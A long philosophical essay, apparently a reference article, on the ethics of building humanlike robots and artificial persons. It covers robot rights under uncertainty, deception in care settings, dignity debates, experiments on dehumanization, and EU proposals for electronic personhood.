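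Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, objects to any programming of an artificial person's goals. Parents also influence what their children value, but children can later question those values, and he thinks programming takes away that choice. He suggests that robot children should grow up gradually, with parents to teach them. The contrast between upbringing and programming is probably too sharp, because some upbringings are close to indoctrination and engineers might make programmed desires revisable. But few companies would want to sell a robot servant that could lose its desire to serve.

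Petersen advises makers to hold back if enough reasonable people, after calm reflection, still disagree with him. He thinks accidentally creating a race of slaves would be far worse than missing out on some happy robots. Since Walker, Bales, Balistreri, Schwitzgebel and Garza all reject willing servitude, his advice seems to count against building such robots for now.

### Whether a robot can complain about being made

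The makers of a laundry robot can also argue that they did not make its life worse, because if they had not designed it to love laundry, they would have built a different robot or none. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. It arises whenever the act someone complains about is also the reason they exist.

One might reply that the makers did deprive something of a better life, because the same body could have run different software. Petersen answers that the makers would then harm the body even more by never switching it on, which he considers absurd.

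Walker compares the makers' defence to telling someone to be glad they were punched once rather than twice, when nobody needed to punch them at all. Petersen thinks this comparison is unfair if the robot's life is worth living. He would compare the robot's situation to being kissed once when it could have been twice.

The defence fails if the robot's life is not worth living, so engineers who knowingly build a robot that will suffer constantly cannot claim to have benefited it by creating it.

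Parfit's own response, applied to robots with tolerable lives, is that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Suppose a company could build a robot with a rich life or one with a dull life, and builds the dull one because it is slightly cheaper. The dull robot has lost nothing, but the company has still chosen the worse outcome for a poor reason. Petersen concedes that this would probably be wrong, but replies that a company can usually build both robots, so the real choice is between a decent life and nothing. He also warns that a rule against creating any life that is less than ideal would forbid most human births.

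Other philosophers appeal to rights. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple in a slave-owning society who had not planned to have children. A slaveholder offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want a yacht. Even if the child's life is worth living, the couple have done something terrible. A natural explanation is that they created a child in order to hand it over to someone who would violate its rights. A company that makes B for sale does much the same.

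In any case, the non-identity problem can excuse only the decision to create someone. It would not excuse an owner who scraps B, just as it does not excuse Schwitzgebel and Garza's imaginary parents, who kill their son to buy a boat. Nor would it excuse an owner who keeps B in service, since B already exists and would be better off free.

Miller raises a different objection, from research ethics. Researchers need the informed consent of their human subjects, and if a maximally humanlike automaton has the same moral status as a human being, they should need its consent too. But the experiments that bring it into existence are over before it can consent. Miller considers adding one component at a time and asking the robot at each stage until it can answer, but by then the work it might have refused would already be done. If even one finished robot said it would not have agreed, the researchers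 would have violated its rights.

Robots cannot consent to being made, but babies do not consent to being conceived either. Miller replies that a foetus develops by a natural process, without anyone experimenting on it. This is true, but before the final assembly there is no robot person to experiment on. The demand for consent is much stronger once the robot is assembled. If it then refuses further tests, the researchers ought to stop, although they may have the most left to learn at that point.

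### What makers owe their robots

A robot that has no complaint about being made can still have claims on its maker. In a passage Schwitzgebel and Garza use as their epigraph, Frankenstein's monster tells his creator, "I ought to be thy Adam". He is asking for the justice and affection that a creator owes his creature, which is more than a stranger could ask of him.

A robot's makers owe it more than strangers do because they are responsible for its existence and many of its features. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare them to parents, employers and gods. Parenthood is the closest model when the robot needs support and develops under its maker's influence, but it fits less well if the robot has mature judgement from the start and so might need little care. Employment could suit someone who takes over an independent robot that willingly accepts the arrangement, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think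 it is usually too weak a model. The comparison to a god fits best when the maker also controls the robot's whole environment. Someone who ran a simulated world with conscious inhabitants could send them disasters or bring back their dead, and would therefore have a god's duty to spare them needless suffering.

Somebody who buys a robot and switches it on, or adopts it from a previous keeper, takes on duties similar to those of the engineers. Citizens who accept policies that let companies abuse robots share responsibility for the abuse.

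A duty to make the robot happy would be easy to fulfil if its maker could adjust what makes it happy. A manufacturer could design the robot to need only electricity and praise, then provide both. The duty therefore has to cover more than pleasant feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention meaningful work, fulfilling relationships and creative achievement.

### The full rights dilemma

Makers of C do not know whether they have any of these duties. Schwitzgebel says that a machine has *debatable personhood* if it is reasonable to think that it might be a person and also reasonable to think that it falls far short of being one. His example of a convincing talker that does not yet meet this standard is a friendly robot guard in a shopping mall, which remembers customers, jokes with them and begs for mercy when attacked. Some customers would believe it had feelings, but experts who knew how it worked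 could be nearly unanimous that it had none.

The situation changes when the experts also have good reason to disagree. Schwitzgebel expects this because AI is improving faster than theories of consciousness are converging. Under some respectable theories, a machine that monitored itself and directed its attention in sophisticated ways would be conscious, while under others consciousness requires biological processes that no foreseeable robot will have.

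A robot's moral status could also be debatable even if everyone knew that it was conscious. Human beings have richer emotions, better reasoning, and more complex relationships and achievements than other animals, so nobody has had to decide which of these matters most. An engineer might build a robot that felt intense pleasure but could hardly reason, or one that reasoned brilliantly but felt almost nothing. Philosophers would disagree about the status of such robots however much they knew about their minds.

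Schwitzgebel calls the resulting problem the *full rights dilemma*. If people deny such robots full rights and the robots are persons, people may enslave and kill them in enormous numbers. If people grant them full rights and the robots are not persons, people may sacrifice their interests, and even their lives, for machines that have no interests.

Granting robots rights would also make it harder to keep people safe. Switching off a dangerous machine could be murder. Developers might want to test how a new AI behaves in a simulated world, without telling it, before releasing it. If the AI is a person, this resembles the treatment of the hero of *The Truman Show*, who does not know that his home town is the set of a TV series.

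### A rescue under uncertainty

Schwitzgebel imagines a fire with six robots of debatable personhood in one room and five human beings in another. The rescuers can reach only one room. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the robots are persons, a figure used only for illustration, since nobody knows how to measure such a chance. Suppose also that the robots share one design, so either all are persons or none are.

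The table compares the fire with an ordinary business decision, in which the owner of 1,000 such robots could permanently erase them to save $10 a month on each.

| Choice | Deaths if the robots are persons (20%) | Deaths if they are not (80%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: save the five humans | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fire: save the six robots | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Business: erase the 1,000 robots | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
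| Business: keep them running | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of deaths is the sum of each possible number of deaths multiplied by its probability. In the fire, denying the robots equal rights leads to 1.2 expected deaths (6 × 0.2), while granting those rights leads to five. Even if the robots turn out to be persons, rescuers who saved the humans lost only one more life than they had to. If they saved the robots, there is an 80% chance that five people died to save robots that were not persons.

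In the business case, by contrast, the owner should not erase the robots. Erasing them would save $10,000 a month but cause 200 expected deaths, a saving of $50 a month for each expected death. The 80% chance of killing nobody is a poor excuse for taking a 20% chance of a massacre. Schwitzgebel compares a similar choice, with a 15% risk, to rolling a die to get a streaming subscription when a bystander will die if it lands on one.

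These results suggest a compromise in which each robot has a fifth of the weight of a human being. Each robot would have a fifth of a vote. Rescuers would save five humans rather than 25 or fewer robots, but would save 26 robots rather than the five humans. A worker could destroy a type C robot that had pinned a colleague to the wall if there were no other way to stop it and the colleague's risk of death were above 20%.

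Schwitzgebel considers a compromise of this kind and finds it unsatisfactory. Nobody in the example thinks a robot is worth a fifth of a person. The robots are worth either as much as a person or far less, so the compromise almost certainly treats them wrongly. It makes them second-class citizens if they are persons. If they are not, a million of them would still have 200,000 votes, and rescuers would sometimes let people die to save a large enough group of machines.

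The compromise is still better than ignoring the uncertainty. It would stop the owner from erasing the robots to save a few dollars, and rescuers from abandoning five people for six machines that probably feel nothing. It is least convincing for voting, where no emergency forces a decision and a manufacturer could keep adding voters.

### Ways to avoid the dilemma

People face these choices only if somebody has already built C. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that building such a machine is optional, since nothing terrible is likely to happen if nobody does. They therefore propose the *Design Policy of the Excluded Middle*, under which developers should avoid creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human being. Developers could still make machines that clearly do not deserve it, or machines that clearly do, if people treat them accordingly.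 The policy would rule out C but permit B if its makers knew what they had made.

If researchers cannot agree on what consciousness requires, the policy might halt some of the most advanced AI projects for decades. Schwitzgebel thinks it would need all the major companies and governments to cooperate, which he considers unlikely. Research on consciousness would reduce the number of unclear cases, which is one reason Schwitzgebel and Garza want it to have priority.

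They also propose an *Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, which would match a robot's appearance to its real moral status. In their example, ASIMO, a small, endearing Honda robot, falls off a ship along with a human stranger. ASIMO cries for help so convincingly that a passenger saves it, and the stranger drowns. The opposite mistake would be to neglect a conscious machine because it looked like a filing cabinet. Flattery's principle of minimising signs of feeling deals only with the first mistake, whereas this policy would also require the makers of D to give it some way to arouse concern. The policy is little help with C, because its makers can't match its appearance to a moral status that nobody knows.

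In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Because software is easy to copy, he fears that people could create suffering on a huge scale before they understood what causes it. His moratorium would apply to B as well as C, because B's makers could mean well without knowing how to prevent its suffering. It would also cover D, because it applies whatever a machine's shape.

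The word "knowingly" could weaken the moratorium. A company that never asked whether its machines might be conscious could claim it had not knowingly taken any risk. A strict version would have to require developers to investigate, but they would soon run into the same disagreements about consciousness that make C so difficult.

Bryson's advice to build only machines to which people owe nothing would still apply after 2050. She defended it in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, but the advice is less harsh than that title, because she explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not "people you own". In her view, a robot can be a servant without being a person, and having servants is good only if no one is dehumanised. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe her advice as a version of their own policy, but hers is stricter because it rules out B even if B's status is clear.

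Miller sympathises with Bryson's aim but thinks it is bad for people to see themselves as masters, even of machines. He suggests she could have written "Robots should be our tools."

Following Bryson's advice would mean giving up whatever good lives such robots might have had. Schwitzgebel counts this as a drawback of his own policy, and Petersen would presumably regret the loss of robots that would have been happy doing laundry. But no robot would exist to miss that happiness, whereas a badly built robot would have to live with the results.

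## Whether making quasi-human robots harms human dignity

The makers of robot A cannot wrong the robot, but they might wrong the people who meet it. Critics complain that such robots are counterfeits, that they deceive or demean their users, that some degrade women, and that they make human beings seem less valuable. Unlike the worry that cruelty to robots makes people cruel, these complaints apply even if everyone treats the robot kindly.

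### Counterfeit people

An AI assistant can telephone a hair salon and book an appointment without the receptionist noticing that the caller is a machine, as Kim and McGill (2024) point out in *AI-induced dehumanization*. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines of this kind "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, and wanted the law to punish anyone who creates them or passes them on. His argument runs roughly as follows:

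1. People can deal with strangers only because they can usually assume that whoever talks and behaves like a person is one.
2. Machines that pass for people make that assumption unsafe.
3. Nobody may damage a trust on which everyone relies.
4. Therefore nobody may make machines that pass for people.

Dennett compared this to forging money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but enough forgeries make people suspicious of every note. He was thinking mainly of AI that converses, but the argument also applies to robot A.

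In a 2020 book, the American law professor Frank Pasquale proposed a similar rule, that robots and AI should not counterfeit humanity, as one of four "new laws of robotics". He is concerned about trust, but he also thinks that a human face or voice has a claim on other people's concern, and that manufacturers who copy it divert some of this concern to machines that have no claim to it. If many manufacturers do this, he expects human relationships to lose value, as real money does when forgeries are common. In *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, two Vatican departments also wrote that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person. They regarded doing so to commit fraud as a grave wrong that could erode trust in society.

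Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money supports compulsory marking of lifelike robots, similar to what some disclosure laws already require, better than it supports a ban. A perfect copy of a banknote does no harm if the printer has stamped "specimen" across it, so what is wrong with forgery is passing the copy off as real. Similarly, a robot with lifelike skin would not fool anyone if it had an obvious mark on its forehead. Dennett could reply that owners will remove the marks, and that governments forbid people to own a forger's printing plates even if they haven't printed anything. But such plates have hardly any honest use, while a lifelike robot could, for example, play the patient when medical students practise breaking bad news.

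It also fits the four test cases unevenly. If B is a person, it may be a counterfeit human being but it is not a counterfeit person. Making B disclose its origin to every shopkeeper would protect other people's trust but harm B, since the word "robot" alone lowered people's ratings of a shop employee in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A rule about bodies would not cover the assistant that books haircuts, which has no body but already passes for human.

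### Deceiving patients

Miller is concerned with people who depend on care. He imagines a care home that introduces an elderly resident to a new carer with a toothy smile, which is in fact a maximally humanlike automaton. If she invites it to sit down for tea, it must either refuse, which may make her suspicious, or pretend to eat the cake. It would need further pretences to talk about its childhood, or to sneeze and shave like anybody else. Miller's argument has three steps:

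1. The designers make the carer seem to be something it is not, so that patients will respond to it as they would to a human being.
2. Doing this to people who cannot easily protect themselves is a kind of fraud.
3. When the strong defraud the weak, they violate the dignity that underlies human rights.

The third step draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who holds that rights exist to protect people too weak to protect themselves. Miller notes that old age and illness already keep many people from enjoying some of their rights, such as the right to work or to attend meetings. Others ought to make up for these losses where they can. They can always refrain from fraud, though, so Miller treats that duty as absolute.

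Miller thinks that a resident who knowingly accepts a quasi-human robot is still duped, though voluntarily, because the machine continues to trigger responses that people normally have to one another. In his view, then, the care home would not end the deception by telling her that it is a robot. He suggests that staff might screen residents beforehand, asking whether they fear such machines or would feel neglected if given one, and offer the robot only to those who don't mind.

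This goes too far. People cry at films although they know the actors are acting, and Miller agrees that nobody has deceived them. He thinks care is different because a film lasts two hours, while a resident may live with the robot for years. That much time makes her more likely to become attached to the robot, but it does not give her a false belief about what it is.

Miller is more convincing when he rejects the idea that a deception is harmless if nobody notices it. He accepts that some deceptions in business are trivial, such as selling crisps in a bag that is mostly air, but he thinks caring for someone is more than a business transaction. Few people would want to die wrongly believing that a devoted nurse was fond of them, even though they may never have felt any harm.

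Miller's argument is strongest for residents who cannot remember that their carer is a machine. A woman with dementia might be told on Monday and still greet it as her nephew on Tuesday. Staff could correct her every morning, which might be cruel, or leave her with the false belief that worries Miller. An obviously mechanical head would make the mistake less likely, because she would see that the carer was a machine whenever she looked at it.

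Miller thinks designers face a dilemma, because a robot that is openly a machine will probably lose much of its bedside manner, while one that hides it deceives people. The dilemma may be less sharp than he supposes. The studies of robot abuse showed that people feel sorry for robots they know to be machines, so a robot that is openly a machine might comfort them too. If the carer were B, it would still be pretending to digest the cake, but its affection for the resident could be real.

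### Treating a machine as a moral partner

Someone might injure her own dignity even if nobody has deceived her. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that people do this when they treat a chatbot as an equal. They rely on the American philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of dignity as a standing to make demands on others and to answer theirs. In Darwall's example, a man is standing on someone's foot. She does not have to persuade him that the world would be better with fewer crushed feet. She can simply demand that he move, and he respects her dignity by moving and sincerely apologising. From this, van der Rijt and colleagues argue as follows:

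1. Respect of this kind is reciprocal, because a person who makes a demand also credits the other with the ability to recognise her right to make it.
2. Chatbots cannot recognise anyone's rights, so they cannot return this respect.
3. Someone who shows it to a chatbot therefore submits to a thing that gives nothing back, and self-respect forbids this.

Their best-known example is Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to make a consul. Having to treat the horse's "opinions" as a colleague's would have humiliated the senators. Similarly, thanking a toaster is harmless fun unless an employer requires it.

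Van der Rijt and colleagues object to only some uses of chatbots. They compare asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo to using a cash machine. Making a complaint is different, because people who complain want somebody to acknowledge that they have been treated badly, and an acknowledgement is worthless unless it is sincere. Advice is also a problem, since an adviser normally takes some responsibility for it. Companion chatbots are the worst case, because their whole purpose is to imitate friendship or love. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that such companions may relieve loneliness, but regard putting one's interests above one's dignity as a typical failure of self-respect.

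The horse example is weaker than it looks, because it was Caligula who humiliated the senators. A senator who asked the horse for advice in private, because he enjoyed it, would have been eccentric but hardly degraded. Parents also apologise to babies, who cannot recognise anyone's moral authority, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that an apology to a baby expresses love, not submission. But politeness to a machine need not express submission either, since it may just be a habit.

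They have a better case against someone who really does overvalue a machine. One of their comparisons is a person who stops saving for retirement to buy luxury food for a pet. An example in Remmers (2019), *The Ethical Significance of Human Likeness in Robotics and AI*, helps show how someone could make the same mistake with a robot. A cleaning robot vacuums the whole floor except for one small carpet, which happens to show the colours of the national flag, so its owner has an engineer reprogram it. If a human cleaner avoided the carpet, his employer could argue with him but could not ask a surgeon to alter his brain. Now suppose that the robot is A and pleads to leave the carpet alone. An owner who lived with a dirty carpet because A kept pleading would be giving a machine the authority of a person.

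Van der Rijt and colleagues wrote about chatbots, though they mention that synthetic voices and animated faces make the illusion harder to resist. A humanlike body would probably make it harder still. However, much of what a care robot does with its body raises no problem on their account. "Lift me onto the bed" is a command, and giving it to a robot with a face is no more demeaning than giving it to one without. A problem would arise if A bruised a resident and the manager told her to complain to the robot. Even if A apologised eloquently, nobody would have acknowledged that the care home had hurt her.

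The argument fits people who know that the robot is a machine but cannot stop treating it as a person, and it is more convincing when an institution gives them no alternative. It does not apply to a resident who sincerely believes that the robot is human, because she is respecting what she takes to be a person. Nor does it clearly apply to someone who knows the truth and plays along.

If the robot is B, the opposite conclusion follows. B can recognise other people's rights, so a resident who hit it and refused to apologise would be the one failing to show respect. With C, she cannot tell whether she owes an apology. Apologising unnecessarily seems a smaller risk than withholding an apology she owes, unless the robot starts to control her life.

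### Sex robots and the image of women

In 2015 the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson helped to launch a campaign against sex robots. She argued that their makers take prostitution as their model. In her view, a man who buys sex attends only to his own wishes and treats the woman as a thing, and a sex robot makes this arrangement permanent. One can set out her argument in three steps:

1. Makers of sex robots mostly copy women's bodies and design the robots never to refuse.
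2. A robot like this represents a woman as something to use.
3. Selling it encourages men to treat women that way, or insults women even if no man's behaviour changes.

The third step contains two claims. The claim about men's behaviour lacks evidence, as does the indirect argument about cruelty. The claim about insult, which does not need such evidence, resembles Nyholm's view that a man who beats a humanoid shows contempt for humanity whatever he does afterwards.

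Miller observes that asking a companion robot for consent is pointless if the supplier has programmed it to agree to its buyer's advances, or even to fall in love with him. Some products also let the buyer choose a character. Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, mentions the sex robot Roxxxy, which has several "personality" settings. Supporters such as David Levy think this could give people an ideal partner. Dylan Evans replies that people want a partner who is free to leave and chooses to stay, which such a robot cannot offer. The robot may therefore disappoint its buyer, but that does not violate anyone's dignity.

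Kate Devlin, a computer scientist who studies sex and technology, gave the best-known reply to Richardson. She agreed that many designs present women as objects but opposed a ban, which she thought would prevent people from exploring better designs. She argued that engineers do not have to copy a pornographic idea of a woman, or make a machine for sexual pleasure look female or even human.

Devlin's reply is a good reason not to ban every sex robot, but in it she concedes much of what Richardson says about robots that look like submissive women. A supporter of Richardson could add that buyers may not want the better designs. If so, Richardson's complaint would justify restricting some products, perhaps including those that simulate resistance or look like children.

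This argument would give no reason to stop making humanlike robot nurses or receptionists, unless their makers also designed them to demean someone. The wrong is clearest when a customer orders a robot copy of a real person without her permission. UBTech envisions companion robots with a particular individual's face and voice. If a woman's former partner owned such a copy of her, she would have grounds for complaint, whether or not the robot affected the position of women in general.

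### Whether humanlike machines make people seem less human

Friedman discusses how humanoid robots could change people's idea of themselves. People might keep looking for new qualities that set human beings apart. The robot Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, has honorary Saudi citizenship and has appeared at a United Nations meeting. Anyone who followed Aristotle in defining human beings as political animals would have to explain why taking part in such events does not make Sophia human.

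People may also come to see themselves as machines. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra calls this "robotomorphy", the reverse of seeing machines as human. Friedman compares it to scientists studying rats to understand human nature and applying their findings to people, which some critics thought gave a distorted picture of human beings. Roboticists such as Hiroshi Ishiguro say they build humanoids partly to find out what it means to be human, so they could make a similar mistake.

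Friedman presents these as possibilities and does not assume that they would be bad. A critic who uses them to argue against making humanlike robots must also show that people who see others as machines respect them less, and that the robots' benefits do not justify this loss. The Vatican's note gives a reason for the first claim, warning that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent can lead people to value one another only for the work they can do.

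But a mechanical view of human beings is much older than robots. Thomas Hobbes held one in the seventeenth century. A surgeon can also regard the heart as a pump and still be kind to patients. It would also be strange if human worth depended on the human face being impossible to copy. Phillips's reason for treating people as equals, that they all belong to one species, would be just as good in a world full of humanlike robots.

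A critic can answer that the harm does not have to come from a philosophical belief. Miller cites two experiments by Ferrari and colleagues in which people felt that robots threatened human distinctiveness, most of all androids that looked exactly like human beings. These experiments tested reactions to appearance, not behaviour. Feeling threatened by a robot is also different from treating other people badly, which Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill set out to study.

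### Kim and McGill's experiments

Kim and McGill, who study consumer behaviour, predicted that people would think less of human beings after seeing a machine that seemed to have emotions. They argue that such a machine seems similar enough to a human to influence people's idea of humans in general. Since people still think it has less of a mind than a human, it lowers their opinion of humans. Similarly, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less.

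In their first study, 195 people watched a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, then rated their support for three proposals: giving factory workers shakes instead of meals, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that track every movement. The table gives the averages from this and three later studies. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which is the size of each difference divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

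| Study | People | Emotional machine compared with | Measure | Averages | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Dancing robot, with robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 and 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 2, ordinary abilities | 451 in the whole study | The same two videos | Seeing people as less than human (1–7) | 3.32 and 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 2, superhuman vision | Part of the same 451 | The same two videos | Seeing people as less than human (1–7) | 2.83 and 3.16 | 0.37 in the opposite direction |
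| 3 | 651 | Therapy program, with survey-analysis program | Seeing people as less than human (1–7) | 3.12 and 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | Article about AI that understands emotion, with article about AI that does not | Humanness of an average person (0–100) | 77.76 and 83.43 | 0.27 |

The second study supports their explanation. Some participants read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. For them, the dancing robot instead led them to see people as more human. Kim and McGill think the extra abilities made the robot seem so different that people contrasted themselves with it. In the third study, another group read about a program that made clever medical diagnoses but did not respond to emotions. Their opinion of human beings (2.92) was about the same as that of the group who read about the survey program. This suggests that apparent emotion matters more than intelligence.

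The fourth study included a choice with a small real consequence. After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, participants chose whether they would receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a $25 draw. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

Kim and McGill report three more studies in their *Methodological Details Appendix*. In one, 202 people read about a smart mirror for home workouts. Those who read about its encouraging messages supported harsh treatment of workers more than those who read about its measurements (a difference of 0.40). In another, with 127 people, 93% of those who read that AI might soon give better emotional support than the people around them chose the Amazon card, against 74% of those who read that AI would never really feel emotions. In the largest, 844 people said how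 many of 5,000 bonus points they would give to charity if they won them. They offered 1,318 on average after seeing a chatty AI shopping assistant with a cartoon mascot, and 1,716 after seeing a plainer version. The mascot made no clear difference when the shopping site had no AI. These results are useful replications with new materials, though the same two researchers ran the studies.

The experiments give some reason to think that humanlike AI can lower people's regard for one another, at least briefly. But the effects are small, and the comparison in the fourth study is hard to interpret. Some participants read an article claiming that AI can "feel" emotions, and others read one claiming that it lacks "intrinsic human empathy". Nobody read a neutral article, so the second article may have raised readers' opinion of human beings rather than the first lowering it. The third study is better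 in this respect because its comparison, a survey program, was fairly neutral.

It is also odd that such a slight change in people's view of the robot should affect their view of human beings. Hardly anyone thought either robot felt anything. Participants rated the dancing Atlas's capacity for feeling at only 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the Atlas doing parkour.

The title of LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary by Kim's university, overstates the results. Participants in the first study gave opinions about imaginary workplaces, and none of them treated a worker badly. Even those who had watched the dancing robot opposed the proposals on average.

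These participants watched a short video or read a description, then answered questions a few minutes later. None of them met a robot in person. A nurse who works beside a robot every day might become colder towards patients, or she might value her colleagues more after noticing how much the robot fails to understand. The experiments cannot show which is more likely.

We can also learn little about robot A from these studies, because Atlas has no human face and nobody would mistake it for a person. If Kim and McGill's explanation is right, a perfect likeness might have no effect on someone it fooled, since she would rate it as fully human and it could not lower her view of humans. Someone who knew that A was a machine but kept responding to it as a person might be affected more strongly than anyone in these studies. Nobody has tested this on a robot that could pass for human, because none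 exists.

### Whether dignity is too vague

Opponents of humanlike robots often say that these harms violate human dignity. Some philosophers doubt that the word "dignity" adds anything. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. One person may also say that sex robots respect the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives, and another that they violate the dignity of women. The European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it.

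Rueda and colleagues also argue that if every human being has a dignity that nothing can take away, no robot can damage it. They suggest a more charitable reading of complaints that dignity was violated, which is that somebody was treated as if they had no dignity. But then the critic has to describe the treatment and explain what was wrong with it. Rueda and colleagues think that "dignity" is often used in place of more specific reasons, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and that the strong emotions it arouses can stop a discussion.

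Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, replied in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025) that people should define a complicated word rather than banish it. He argues that dignity in human rights law is a political idea meant to prevent atrocities, so judging it as philosophical theory is a mistake. He also rejects the complaint that dignity has Western and Christian roots, since "ethics" and "artificial intelligence" are Western terms too. He thinks that people who attack dignity undermine the rights that allow them to speak.

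Green exaggerates the disagreement. Rueda and colleagues mainly object to loose uses of the word "dignity" and ask for more concrete arguments, which is close to his own advice. He is right that a vague idea can be politically valuable, and the Universal Declaration is a good example. But even if the word helps to stop governments from torturing prisoners, it may not help an engineer much in deciding whether it is acceptable to give a robot silicone skin.

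All but one of these arguments can be restated without the word "dignity". Dennett's argument is about trust and would lose nothing. Miller's could refer to honesty and consent, and Richardson's to the equality of women. The worry about seeing people as machines would become a prediction about how people will treat one another, which researchers can test. The exception is van der Rijt and colleagues' argument, because its conclusion depends on their definition of dignity as the standing to make and answer moral demands. They have done what Green recommends. Their argument is still open to the objection about babies, but readers can see what they would have to accept to agree with it.

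Being specific about what "dignity" means can also settle some disputes. A supporter of care robots may mean that a man can get to the toilet without calling for help, while an opponent may mean that he should have someone to talk to. These aims are compatible, since a care home could buy a machine that helps him walk and have staff spend the time it saves talking with him.

### When human likeness matters

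Remmers thinks that human likeness has no ethical significance by itself, but that designers can use it in ways that matter ethically. Most useful robots are not much like people. Even robots that work closely with people depend more on how they move and respond than on having a human shape. People also treat dolls and pets as human, and nobody regards this as a serious moral problem.

Remmers thinks social robots differ because users do not freely choose to treat the machine as a person. The design encourages them to, and sometimes the product will not work properly unless they do. This could lead to emotional attachment, robots replacing human relationships, manipulation against the user's interests, and confusion about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

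Remmers is less convincing when he doubts that any of this is deception. He argues that distinguishing authentic from deceptive behaviour presupposes that machines could have real mental states, which engineers are not trying to create. But a resident who believes that her robot carer grew up in the next village has a false belief, whether or not machines can have mental states.

His main point holds despite this objection. The same lifelike face could be harmless on a museum guide and objectionable on a companion that looks hurt whenever a lonely customer tries to cancel a subscription. On this view, making A resemble a human being does not in itself wrong anyone, but its makers do wrong people if they use the resemblance to cheat, exploit or insult them. Critics can say which of these has happened without first agreeing on what dignity is.

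### What a human face adds to a care robot

As Miller explains, the case for care robots is that more people live to an age when they need constant help, their relatives often live far away, and few workers want to provide that help for the wages offered. This is a good argument for machines that help with care, but the machines need not look human.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help them move around. The caregivers generally liked the idea, especially for transporting things and heavy physical work, but were less keen on using robots for tasks that require close personal interaction. They expected less work, lower risk and more independence for patients, but worried about reliability, human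 oversight and jobs. The study did not compare humanlike robots with others, but none of the benefits the caregivers mentioned obviously requires a robot to look human.

Miller describes a similar division of labour proposed by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Aimee van Wynsberghe. They think robots can take over tasks in which only the result matters, such as lifting a patient safely, but people should keep activities that are valuable in themselves, such as telling a story or playing a game. A humanlike appearance would make the most difference in the activities they reserve for people.

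For some physical care, a robot's face might even be a disadvantage. Many people find it embarrassing to have a stranger wash them, and some would probably prefer a machine. If the machine had eyes that seemed to look at them, they might still be embarrassed.

The best argument for giving robots a human face is that it could comfort lonely people. Miller accepts that a robot with humanlike expressions could plausibly do this. Van der Rijt and colleagues mention evidence that artificial companions can relieve loneliness, but it comes from chatbots, so it does not show that a companion needs a lifelike body. In 2018 a Japanese man, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding with a holographic character that was clearly not human.

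A companion that is always available might also leave its owner with less reason to see other people. Friedman draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of *moral deskilling*, the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. Someone who spends every evening with a robot that never interrupts or sulks may become less patient with friends who do. This concern is reasonable for a person who could otherwise go out and meet people, but much weaker for a bedridden resident who has outlived her friends and might otherwise be alone.

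Miller thinks old people are left alone because rich societies value them too little, as the low pay of care workers shows. In his view, a society with better priorities would have little reason to build humanlike carers. That may be true, but withholding a robot from a lonely resident would not raise care workers' wages. The danger is that a robot's convincing face makes it easier to believe the resident already has company, so that relatives visit less or managers employ fewer staff.

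Miller also asks what would happen if such a robot cost less than a human carer and a patient found it repulsive. The care home might treat her wish for a human carer as an expensive taste and charge her extra, in which case only patients who could afford the charge would be able to refuse the robot.

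## What law and design rules say about humanlike robots

A care home that charged residents extra to avoid a humanlike robot would be ignoring a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, but it would probably not break any law written specifically for robots. Legislators have so far focused more on whether a machine can be a legal person than on what it is allowed to look like.

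### Electronic persons in Europe

In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six ways of compensating people whom robots injure. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The sixth was to create a legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

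The Parliament was worried about a gap in liability law. Suppose a delivery robot that learns from experience turns unexpectedly and knocks down a cyclist. If nobody can trace the accident to a particular human, the cyclist may not know whom to sue. If the robot were legally an electronic person, it could compensate the cyclist from a fund, much as a company pays from its assets.

The Parliament's criteria for a "smart robot" included autonomy, the ability to adapt and at least a minor physical body, but did not require a mind or a human face. A might therefore have become an electronic person as easily as B. The Parliament also accepted that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

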